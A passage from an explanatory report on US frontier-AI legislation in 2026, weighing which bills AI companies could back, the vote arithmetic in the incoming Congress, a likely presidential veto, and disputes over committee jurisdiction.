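The companies' general proposals show which bills they could support without contradicting themselves, but none of the proposals endorses a particular bill.

Anthropic has the least reason to object. SAFE and the revised FRONTIER Act fit the principles that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out in November better than Anthropic's October draft does. If the company supported those bills only if a judge had to approve every suspension, it would be returning to the position in its October draft.

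Judging by its June design, OpenAI would want to weaken the emergency orders in FRONTIER and keep the original clause on state law. MONITOR would create something close to the licensing agency that Sam Altman asked for in 2023, so OpenAI couldn't easily call licensing extreme, though it could explain why it has changed its mind.

The three newer bills rely on the Commerce Department instead of an industry-funded body like Google's FARO. FRONTIER would license only verifiers independent of the industry. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed any policy that delayed American releases by even a month, so MONITOR would be the hardest bill for Meta to accept. Microsoft proposed licences in 2023, and its response to MONITOR will show whether it still wants them.

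Some critics want to go much further than any of these bills. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### The new Congress and the veto

Lau and colleagues reported that the November elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Democrats will take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then will expire, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

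In a poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is weaker support for the bills than it seems, because the question combined AI with data centres. A voter who objects to a noisy data centre nearby may have no opinion about licensing models.

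Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so an AI bill that every Democrat supported would still need four Republicans. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks this is probably possible, and names Josh Hawley and John Kennedy among the Republican senators who want action. Overriding a veto is much harder. It normally takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House would have to join them.

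AP reported that President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, which he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. He would have another reason to veto FRONTIER, because its written findings and appeals would limit the discretion his administration now has over models.

Supporters could attach AI rules to a bill that the president can't easily refuse, such as one that keeps the government open. Supporters of the ban on state AI laws tried this in 2025 and failed. A small, popular provision is more likely to survive than a new regulator. Wiblin suggests that whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and a requirement that companies be able to shut down their systems might win enough votes to override a veto. These measures would give officials better information. He warns, however, that a stronger bill might have to be weakened until it was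 of little use.

Democrats also disagree about which committees should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special committee on AI. Some incoming chairs lobbied against one to protect their committees' authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee with the House, but he lost the leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hadn't taken a position.

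The choice of committee affects what kind of regulator Congress creates. FRONTIER went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). A rival bill from Representative Ted Lieu went to the homeland security committee and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast noted that Lieu's bill excludes systems that a company doesn't offer to others and incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that became public two days before he introduced it.

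A single committee could notice such gaps and decide which department should be in charge. It would also give the companies one small group of legislators to lobby. Existing committees have experienced staff and could start in January, but they have been slow so far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.
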